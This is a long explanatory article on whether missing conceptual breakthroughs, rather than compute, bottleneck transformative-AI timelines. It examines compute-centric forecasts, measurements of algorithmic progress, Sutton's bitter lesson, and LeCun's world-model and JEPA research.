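# Missing conceptual breakthroughs as the bottleneck on transformative AI timelines

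## The claim that human-level AI is waiting for new ideas

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do. Much of the industry is betting that it can build such AI by enlarging and refining its existing systems, the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some well-known researchers think this will not work, or not by itself, because human-level AI requires at least one idea that nobody has had yet.

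Speakers expressed both views at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Dario Amodei, head of Claude's maker, Anthropic, said that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two (Fortune, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's.

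The disagreement matters a great deal for predicting when advanced AI will arrive, because forecasters can extend trends in computing power and spending but have no such trend for an idea nobody has had yet. Many forecasts also concern a somewhat different milestone, transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This difference affects the argument.

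### How developers build language models, and what scaling means

An LLM is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network processes huge amounts of text and tries to predict what comes next, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. The second stage, post-training, makes this text predictor useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a computer can check. Many recent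 models also learn at this stage to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Finally, developers add a harness, software that supplies the model's memory, tools and working loop, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

Scaling means using this recipe with more computation, more data and larger networks. Results have improved with size reliably enough that companies have bet very large sums on the pattern. Training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold, according to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has climbed 3.5-fold a year, and multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold growth. Since the start of 2025, a growing share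 of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question, so people who say in 2026 that scaling will be enough usually count these as scaling too.

### From computing power to a date

A compute-centric forecast dates human-level AI by when developers will be able to afford enough computation. The forecaster first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who pioneered the method, worked from the number of operations the human brain performs each second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy worked from the computation it would take to train something like a brain. The forecaster then projects chip prices and how much developers will spend, to find when somebody could pay for that much computation. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer calculations, so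 forecasters count in effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose, as an invented example, that human-level AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Training computation grows fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and reaches the requirement in a little over two and a half years. If the requirement is instead a million times today's level, reaching it takes just over five years. A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by only about two and a half years, provided that growth continues at this rate, so the method can produce usable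 dates from very rough guesses about the brain.

It also means the dates are sensitive to growth rates. Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050. Tom Davidson's later model, which added the speed-up from AI doing AI research, first gave 2040 for AGI. Computation and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with the newer figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the history of these methods in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That group has itself dropped the comparison with the brain and instead sets the requirement by extrapolating the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete.

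All these forecasts share an assumption, however they fill in the numbers: there is some quantity of effective compute that would be enough.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that ideas are missing is a denial of that assumption, plus a further claim about time. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Today's methods lack some ability.
2. Transformative AI needs that ability.
3. More compute, more data and ordinary engineering will not supply it.
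4. The idea that would supply it will take a long time to arrive.

Therefore compute-centric dates are too early.

People rarely state all four premises. Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and is the best-known critic of LLMs, as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He argues that they predict text without understanding the world. *Beyond big models*, an article by Brodsky for IBM, reports that most researchers in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence believe deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) will not reach AGI alone. Both views cover premises 1 and 3, but neither includes a date.

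Premise 3 is hard to pin down because it depends on where ordinary engineering stops and a new idea begins. A conceptual breakthrough here means one that makes something possible, or achievable with far fewer resources, when more compute and ordinary engineering on existing methods would not. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists training models to reason step by step, under 2024, among the landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs, alongside the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs run. Someone else could reasonably call it engineering, since reinforcement learning was decades old by then. Hassabis blurs the line further in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, where he told Kantrowitz (2026) that by scaling up he means something that "also involves innovation". People who believe in scaling and people who believe in missing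 ideas can therefore both see the same few years of progress as confirming their view. Compute-centric forecasts already allow for a steady supply of modest ideas through the efficiency term, so the missing idea has to add an ability, not merely do the old job with fewer resources.

Even if the first three premises are true, they imply that compute alone will not be enough, but they don't establish when human-level AI will arrive. Astral Codex Ten makes this objection to the common argument that AGI is too distant to worry about because LLMs cannot become AGI and a new paradigm is necessary.

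Some made-up dates show why. Say a forecast puts the necessary computation in 2032. If somebody finds the idea in 2028 and developers need three years to turn it into a working system, it is ready in 2031, before the computation is, and the forecast stands. If the discovery comes in 2040, the system arrives in 2043 and the forecast was eleven years early. Premises 1 to 3 are true in both cases. Roughly speaking, the arrival date is the later of two dates, the one on which the computation becomes affordable and the one on which the idea is found and developed. (Only roughly, because a new method may need much more or much less computation than the old ones, which moves the first date too.)

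"A long time" in premise 4 therefore means longer than the compute forecast leaves. In 2020, when the median forecast was 2050, a missing idea could take thirty years to arrive without causing a delay. If the forecast is 2030, an idea that arrives in 2034 delays human-level AI. Shorter compute-centric forecasts have thus made premise 4 easier to satisfy. They have also made the conclusion less comforting, since human-level AI could arrive four years later than forecast and still come in the 2030s.

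### A dead end, or one or two ideas short

People who share these premises hold two rather different positions. LeCun holds the strong one. In an April 2026 lecture, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he presented LLMs as essentially a dead end. He argued that machines need to predict the results of their actions to act sensibly, and that learning to do this takes a new approach that uses video, audio and scientific data instead of large amounts of text. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to try it.

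Hassabis holds the weak version of this claim. He told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, in areas such as memory, learning after training, and long-term planning. He allowed that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet on needing the breakthroughs. He was more confident that large foundation models, the broad class of pre-trained models that includes LLMs, will be a key component of the final system. He sees only one open question here, which is whether they will be the only component. He named LeCun as someone he disagrees with on this.

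The weak and strong versions differ in how much of the existing work survives. On the weak version, an idea can be added to models that already write, program and do mathematics, and everything developers have learned about training them still applies. On the strong version, a successor has to match LLMs at whatever they do well or manage without it. Astral Codex Ten grades the positions in between by treating AI methods as a family tree and asking what the last common ancestor of AGI and LLMs would be. For LeCun, it is deep learning as it stood before the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, expects a combination of insights from deep learning with something else. For Hassabis, the ancestor is more or less the current model. Even on the strong version, the field would not have to start over, because AGI would very likely still use neural networks.

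In early 2026, the gap in timelines between the strong version of the claim and weaker ones was smaller than the rhetoric suggested. LeCun said that within five years we might, at the very best, be convinced that we were on a good path to human-level intelligence. A couple of months earlier, Hassabis had put AGI five to ten years away. The two forecasts could both be right. LeCun expects progress to take a while because, he says, the problem has always proved harder than people thought in 70 years of AI research. This history supports premise 4 equally well whichever ability turns out to be missing.

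### Transformative without being human-level

Premise 2 gets less scrutiny than the others, perhaps because readers easily take "transformative" to mean "human-level". Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and he also requires physical skill. Under a definition like that, a system missing any of these abilities isn't AGI, so premise 2 is true by definition.

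Transformative AI is different from human-level AI. The standard account of the term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky explained that such a system might lack "many abilities humans have" and still bring about major changes in the world. He described several ways this could happen. AI might do all the scientific work needed to develop a technology that remakes the economy. It might perform, at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance or autonomous weapons might also be enough on their own to cause such changes.

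A recent result in mathematics shows that the ability to prove a theorem can run far ahead of the ability to explain the proof. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. The proof still lacks an explanation. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest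 Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version that people could read passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Mathematicians who find a proof can usually tell a colleague why it works, so this is an obvious gap. It matters to someone who wants to learn from the proof, but not to someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true. A drug or chip design could likewise be worth a lot of money even if nobody could explain why it works. The gap is also weak evidence for premise 3, because further training may close it, and part of the problem may be that the proof has no short version.

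Premise 2 is strongest for abilities that nearly all work draws on. If AI systems could not cope with unexpected events or improve at a job by doing it, they would fall short in most occupations, and the route through wages would be blocked. The route through science needs less breadth, but Karnofsky's wording still requires all the necessary functions of a scientist. If a system lacked one of them, people would have to perform it at human speed.

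Premise 2 may matter most for AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that he found two supposed limits of current methods especially plausible, one on learning continuously and the other on learning from little data. He was not sure that automating AI research required overcoming either one. He thought much larger versions of existing systems might do all or almost all of that research, with the experience of a whole fleet of working agents making up for how slowly each one learns. If so, he would expect the new paradigms to follow soon afterwards.

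## Whether more compute can substitute for a missing idea

Compute-centric forecasts treat ideas and computation as interchangeable, so that enough extra compute can make up for a missing idea. Premise 3 is that more compute, more data and ordinary engineering will not supply the missing ability. This implies that either no amount of compute could replace this particular idea, or the amount needed is more than anyone could afford.

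### What counts as a new idea

Ordinary engineering is work where people already know what they want to improve and how to tell whether they have succeeded, such as tuning settings, cleaning data or making code run faster on a new chip. A past discovery counts as an insight if researchers without it would not have reached the same result at an affordable cost, even with more chips and several more years of ordinary engineering. This test is often inconclusive.

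More compute could not realistically have substituted for backpropagation. This algorithm uses centuries-old calculus to work out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, going backwards from the output layer by layer. Without it, a researcher could nudge each weight in turn and see whether the error shrinks. That works, but it takes one run of the network per weight, so a network with a billion weights needs a billion runs for a single round of adjustments. Backpropagation gives the same information for roughly the compute of three runs.

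The transformer is harder to classify as either a new idea or good engineering. It lets each word in a passage draw directly on the others, whereas the older LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about ten on small compute budgets and by a factor of hundreds on large ones. Someone who tried the transformer only on tiny models could reasonably have called it good engineering.

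Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It needs no extra training. A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential calculation for each word it produces, so it can't solve a problem in one go if the problem needs more steps than that. Writing the steps down gets around this limit, because the model can continue from what it has already written. A larger network with more layers has a higher limit, but a long enough problem will always exceed it, so for long calculations chain-of-thought prompting did something that a bigger model alone could not.

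People disagree most about reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a successor to LLMs, classes it among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* replied that it can count as efficiency, since a small model with this training matches a larger one without it. The commenter added that the training also made advanced mathematics and software tool use possible, which had been "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both claims could be right, about different tasks. The technique also depended on earlier scaling. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points to signs that the technique works very badly below a certain model size, because a model has to get some answers right before there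 is anything to reward.

Whether something counts as an insight depends on the goal and the budget. Premise 3 can be true for proving long theorems but false for answering exam questions, even if the same idea helps with both.

### How forecasters convert an idea into compute

Forecasters usually convert new ideas into computation using the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same performance with one tenth of the computation, it counts as a tenfold gain, and the forecaster treats its discovery as though every computing budget had grown tenfold. With training computation growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth. A forecast that wrongly assumed such an idea would be found should therefore be pushed back by about 17 months, which is too short a delay to put AGI in a different era.

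Most ideas are worth far less. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a modified transformer that adds a feedback pass during training. An ordinary model of the same size needs 1.38 times as much text to do equally well, but the extra pass makes training about 1.25 times as expensive, so the net gain is 1.38 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.10. When developers can enlarge both the model and its training data, spending the extra money on a bigger ordinary model works about as well, so compute can substitute almost perfectly for an idea like this.

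The conversion stops working when the old method levels off. In the invented example below, both methods have a 60% error rate with one unit of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation halves the new method's error rate, but halves only the part of the old method's error rate above a 20% floor.

| Target error rate | Old method needs | New method needs | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
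| 40% | 10 units | about 4 units | about 2.6 |
| 30% | 100 units | 10 units | 10 |
| 25% | 1,000 units | about 18 units | about 55 |
| 15% | no amount is enough | 100 units | undefined |

The old method cannot reach 15% with any amount of compute, but a forecaster who compared the methods at 30% would report a tenfold gain and conclude that ten times the compute does the same job. Gundlach and colleagues account for this case in their formal definition, where the gain is undefined once the old method plateaus. Measured gains therefore mostly concern levels of performance that the old method could also reach, and they will tend to miss ideas whose main contribution is a new ability.

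Something like a floor does appear in the standard formula for language models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens (word fragments), a widely used 2022 fit, the "Chinchilla" scaling law, gives

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Making the model larger shrinks only the middle term. By this formula, an infinitely large model would still need about 320 billion tokens to match a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so unlimited size reduces the data needed by less than four fifths. In an essay transcribed in Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the same law to argue that size barely helps a model learn from less data. If the missing ability is learning from a handful of examples, this is fairly good evidence for premise 3. But the law describes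 only current training methods, and developers can also generate more data.

A missing ability can also limit what a whole workforce of AI systems produces, even with unlimited compute, though that limit can be very high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Many economic models merge the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the researcher who led the first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, people must do the tasks that AI can't, and the different tasks are hard to substitute for each other. With the paper's preferred value for that difficulty, unlimited compute raises research output at most about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, but the ceiling is above 350-fold if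 AI can do 90% of them.

### What measurements of past progress found

If new ideas have mostly brought small, steady gains in efficiency, forecasters can extrapolate them like chip prices. For a while the evidence seemed to support this view. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 231 models on standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each year's algorithms multiplied the effective size of the model and its data. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly five to 14. Extrapolating that rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, while physical computation grew about a millionfold. They estimated the transformer's contribution at between threefold and 46-fold.

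The team never observed a gain of 22,000 between two actual models. It also warned that some ideas might help only at large scale and that its method could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Later work suggests both problems are serious.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models themselves instead of comparing published scores. They swapped individual components of a small transformer for older versions and measured how much extra computation each swap required. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and together they saved less than the individual results implied. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. The part of the transformer's loss above an irreducible minimum was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093. For the LSTM, the power was −0.067.

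That small difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage nearly double with every tenfold increase in computation. Calculated from the published fits, the advantage is about 13-fold at 10^17 operations and about 340-fold at 10^22, roughly where the trend among notable models stood in 2023, though the largest training runs used far more. By the same curves, an LSTM would need around 3,000 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 10^22 operations. At fivefold growth a year, compute could on paper have replaced even the transformer at that scale, with a delay of about five years.

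Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step counts the same, 88% of it came from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. The correction is closer to careful measurement than to a new concept. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

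If nobody invented anything after the transformer and developers simply trained bigger ones, their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. This changes how to read the efficiency term in a forecast, because part of what looked like a stream of new ideas was the transformer becoming more valuable as budgets grew.

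The 3,360-fold total is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can lower it to 485 or raise it to about 36,000, even when the curves still match the experimental results. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, pointed out for Epoch AI that the team extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. He also accepts that his own earlier estimate may have been much too high. His best guess for all software progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

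Better data probably explains much of the rest. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), contrasting Llama 2, trained largely on unselected web pages, with Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Patel and Han then tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), written for the Dwarkesh Podcast. They trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Collecting and filtering text is clearly ordinary engineering, so this result counts against the view that progress has depended on a series of conceptual discoveries.

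Patel and Han think the recipes still mattered, mainly because they made large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. Their own models were too small to run into most of those problems. This also weakens the five-year figure for LSTMs, since nobody knows whether an LSTM could have used 3,000 times the computation without breaking down.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) appears to offer the best evidence for scaling. It compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, computation accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best models' training computation rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. Below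 the frontier, ideas and data mattered more, and major developers cut the computation needed to reach one modest score by a factor of 50.

But a comparison like this can only measure the effects of things that differ between models. If nearly every model in the sample is a transformer, the transformer explains almost none of the variation, however much they all depend on it. The result is good evidence that money and chips produced most of the improvement once the field had the transformer, but it tells us little about whether they could have done so without it, which is what premise 3 is about.

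### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of growing computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped in the short term, but these systems were later outperformed by search or learning on faster machines.

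Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the system. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. Its designers built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation.

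That example has since become somewhat more favorable to Sutton, because transformers, which have less of this structure built in, have spread to vision too. Brooks's broader point still holds, since somebody had to invent the transformer. Sutton's lesson is about which ideas last. He doesn't claim that a field can do without them, and search and learning were once new ideas too. His lesson suggests that a missing idea would probably be general and improve with scale, as the transformer did, so a proposal that hard-codes how people think the mind works should arouse some suspicion.

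### Whether scaling resumes where it stopped

Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, grants that current methods may run out and argues that forecasters can mostly ignore it. While LLMs keep turning scale into results, AI companies have little reason to risk money on a replacement. If LLMs stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" as the companies try proposals that are already lying around. Scaling then continues "from wherever it left off", so the LLM trend gives roughly the right date even if LLMs are not what gets there. (This is separate from his estimate of how long a new paradigm usually takes to arrive.)

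The move to reasoning models fits Alexander's rule quite well. Reinforcement learning already existed, and once companies applied it at scale, post-training supplied a growing share of the gains. The transformer fits the rule less well. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM's curve was still falling, so by that measure the old method had not stopped improving. The transformer's curve was steeper, so progress did not simply continue at the old rate, and the rule would have predicted too little of it.

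His own list of landmarks contains a worse fit, since it jumps from the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. Slow computers explain only part of that gap, and today's companies have plenty of fast ones. In 1969 a famous book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert drew the field's attention to what single-layer networks could not do. Paul Werbos described a remedy, backpropagation for neural networks, in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only in 1986.

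"A few months" also looks optimistic compared with more recent history. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides this history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The first age of research lasted about eight years, though the dates are approximate. However, researchers have begun looking for new ideas without waiting for progress to stall. Sutskever's new company has raised $3 billion, and LeCun's is already working on a successor to LLMs.

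Companies might also fail to recognise the right proposal. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and a quick trial would reject such methods. A large budget helps by paying for bigger trials. Forethought argues that even a clumsy transformer would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 scale.

A bigger weakness is that Alexander's mechanism works only if progress visibly stalls. If LLMs lack one ability but keep improving at everything else, revenue keeps rising and nothing forces developers to change course. A new method might also start below the level LLMs have already reached. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, drawing on Byrnes, objected that reinforcement learning cannot turn a system trained to imitate text into one that keeps learning, because developers would have to train it that way from the start.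 Such a system would have to learn much of what LLMs can already do from scratch. Alexander's argument is therefore much more convincing if the missing idea is an addition to LLMs, as Hassabis expects, than if it is a replacement for them, as LeCun expects.

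## LeCun's argument that world models are missing

The successor LeCun proposes is built around a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. People use one when they move a cup away from the edge of a table before it falls. LeCun laid out his plan a few months before ChatGPT came out, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), where he asks how machines could learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it largely by observation. In February 2025 he told an audience in Paris that AI systems need to learn "mental models of how the world works" from sensory input, according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. By then he was also advising researchers not to work on LLMs.

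His case combines several arguments, and some are much better than others.

### Errors that build up

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun has argued in many talks that long answers will therefore tend to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

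P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With one error per thousand tokens, a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate tenfold only allows answers ten times as long at the same reliability, so on this argument scaling delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that models never recover from errors. Reasoning models often notice their own mistakes and go back to fix them. If a model that has gone off course recovers with probability r at each token, its chance of being on course settles at r / (r + e), where e is the error rate per token, instead of falling to zero. With e at 0.001 and r at 0.01, that is about 91%, however long the text. Outside checks help even more. Under the formula, with one permanent error per million lines,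 the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had about one chance in 24 million of being correct. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so the errors weren't permanent.

LeCun partly answers this in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says that systems which generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them are no longer pure LLMs. He calls this method a very primitive form of search. If so, the formula is an argument against pure LLMs, which developers no longer rely on for hard problems. The formula also applies to his own alternative, because a world model that predicts many steps ahead has to feed each prediction into the next. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from LeCun's former laboratory at Meta, reports that accuracy falls as these chains of predictions get longer.

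### Text and a child's eyesight

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. His April lecture slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), compare an LLM's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. An LLM typically trains on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If two million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte a second, the child has received 1.1 × 10^14 bytes through vision alone.

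The two totals are about equal, so the comparison depends on what the bytes contain. LeCun concedes that video is redundant but says it contains a lot of information about how the world works, according to *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, The Next Web's report on a talk he gave in July 2026. But children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still develop common sense, though they can learn from touch, hearing and their own movements.

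Text has also turned out to contain more about the physical world than LeCun expected. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no future GPT would learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it. Little more than a year later, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

Models can also be trained on video. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of it, over 60 times the four-year-old's waking life. Cosmos, a video model from the chipmaker Nvidia, trained on 20 million hours, or about 1,250 times as much as the child. Neither is close to a four-year-old's competence. The byte count is therefore poor evidence that text is the problem, but the comparison suggests that current methods learn far less from each hour of experience than a child does. That still supports premise 3 if more video won't close the gap.

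### Predicting consequences

The argument about planning is the most important of the three. LeCun defines a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A system with a world model can predict the results of different actions and choose the one that best serves its goal, even if the goal is new to it. In his account, an LLM-based agent acts from habits learned in training without first predicting the results, so developers have to train it for every kind of situation it may face. According to Brown University, he told his audience there that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which might make them dangerous.

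He also wants planning at several levels. His slides use the example of travelling from an office at New York University to Paris. The top-level plan is to get to the airport, the plan below it is to go down to the street and find a taxi, and lower levels handle the movements. Predictions at the top level can reach further ahead because they leave out most details.

LeCun says he worked for at least ten years on building such a model by training a network to predict the next frame of a video, just as an LLM predicts the next word. Prediction works for words because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next word a probability, but there are too many possible next frames to list. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view, and a network that has to make a single prediction produces a blurry average of the possibilities.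 LeCun compares the solution to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule.

### How a JEPA works

His proposed solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoder turns an image or video into a representation (a long list of numbers), and its predictor works only with representations.

During training, the system hides patches of a video. The encoder processes the visible patches, and the predictor estimates the representation of the hidden ones. A second copy of the encoder processes the original video to produce the target representation, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the estimate and the target. An LLM has to predict the actual next token, but this system's target is a learned representation. The encoder can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such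 as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

This freedom creates a problem known as collapse, in which the encoder gives every video the same representation, so the predictions are perfect but the system has learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by making the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first, so the training algorithm cannot adjust the second encoder directly. A newer version, LeJEPA, pushes the representations of different inputs to spread out in a bell curve in every direction, which a constant output can't do.

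To control a robot, the system must also predict the effects of actions. Developers train a new predictor that takes the current representation and an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, and predicts the representation of the next frame. The robot is then given a photograph of the goal. The planner samples hundreds of possible actions, predicts the result of each and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal's representation. It then samples new actions similar to the ones it kept, and repeats this process several times. The robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and plans again.

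### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained the action predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They tested the system on the same type of arm in two laboratories absent from the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, an earlier robot model that they had trained further to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
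|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The team also tested Cosmos, which predicts video, in one of the laboratories. It never completed the pick-and-place tasks, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds despite considering ten times as many candidate actions. This is decent evidence that predicting representations reduces the computation needed for planning.

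It is much weaker evidence that JEPA can plan in LeCun's sense. For the pick-and-place tasks, researchers gave the robot intermediate photographs showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so people had already done the higher-level planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, the search looked only one action ahead, and each action moved the arm at most 13 centimetres. The team also tried different camera positions by hand until it found one that worked well. Planning a trip to Paris would take much more than a larger version of the same experiment.

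### The 2026 papers and AMI Labs

LeCun and his collaborators have since worked to make JEPAs simpler and more reliable. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one that learns directly from pixels and plans in its own representation space. Two papers from May 2026 then made clearer what the approach can and cannot do.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that training recovers the variables that drive a scene, such as position and velocity, from images that mix them together if the variables are independent, follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and drift in a simple random way. The recovered variables can differ from the real ones only by a rotation or reflection.

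The proof depends on the similarity between representations of successive moments. Suppose each real variable has a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next. A linear function of the variables keeps that correlation, but a quadratic part has a correlation of only ρ^2 and a cubic part only ρ^3. If ρ is 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and about 0.73. LeJEPA's training rewards similarity between successive representations, so any nonlinear part makes the score worse. The team also proves that plans made in the recovered space are as good as plans made with the real variables, provided that the costs don't change under rotation.

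They also prove the converse, that among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and simple added noise, only Gaussian ones come with this guarantee. Real scenes often break these conditions. A cup is either on the table or on the floor, and objects that collide don't move independently. The theorem rules out guaranteed linear recovery, but a JEPA may still recover a variable with its scale stretched or squeezed. Silicon Sands News' *TECH-EXTRA*, whose author has published a competing approach, therefore goes too far in treating the result as a hard limit that scaling cannot overcome. A rotation can also mix several causes together, and *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) proposes using actions to separate them, with a guarantee under further assumptions.

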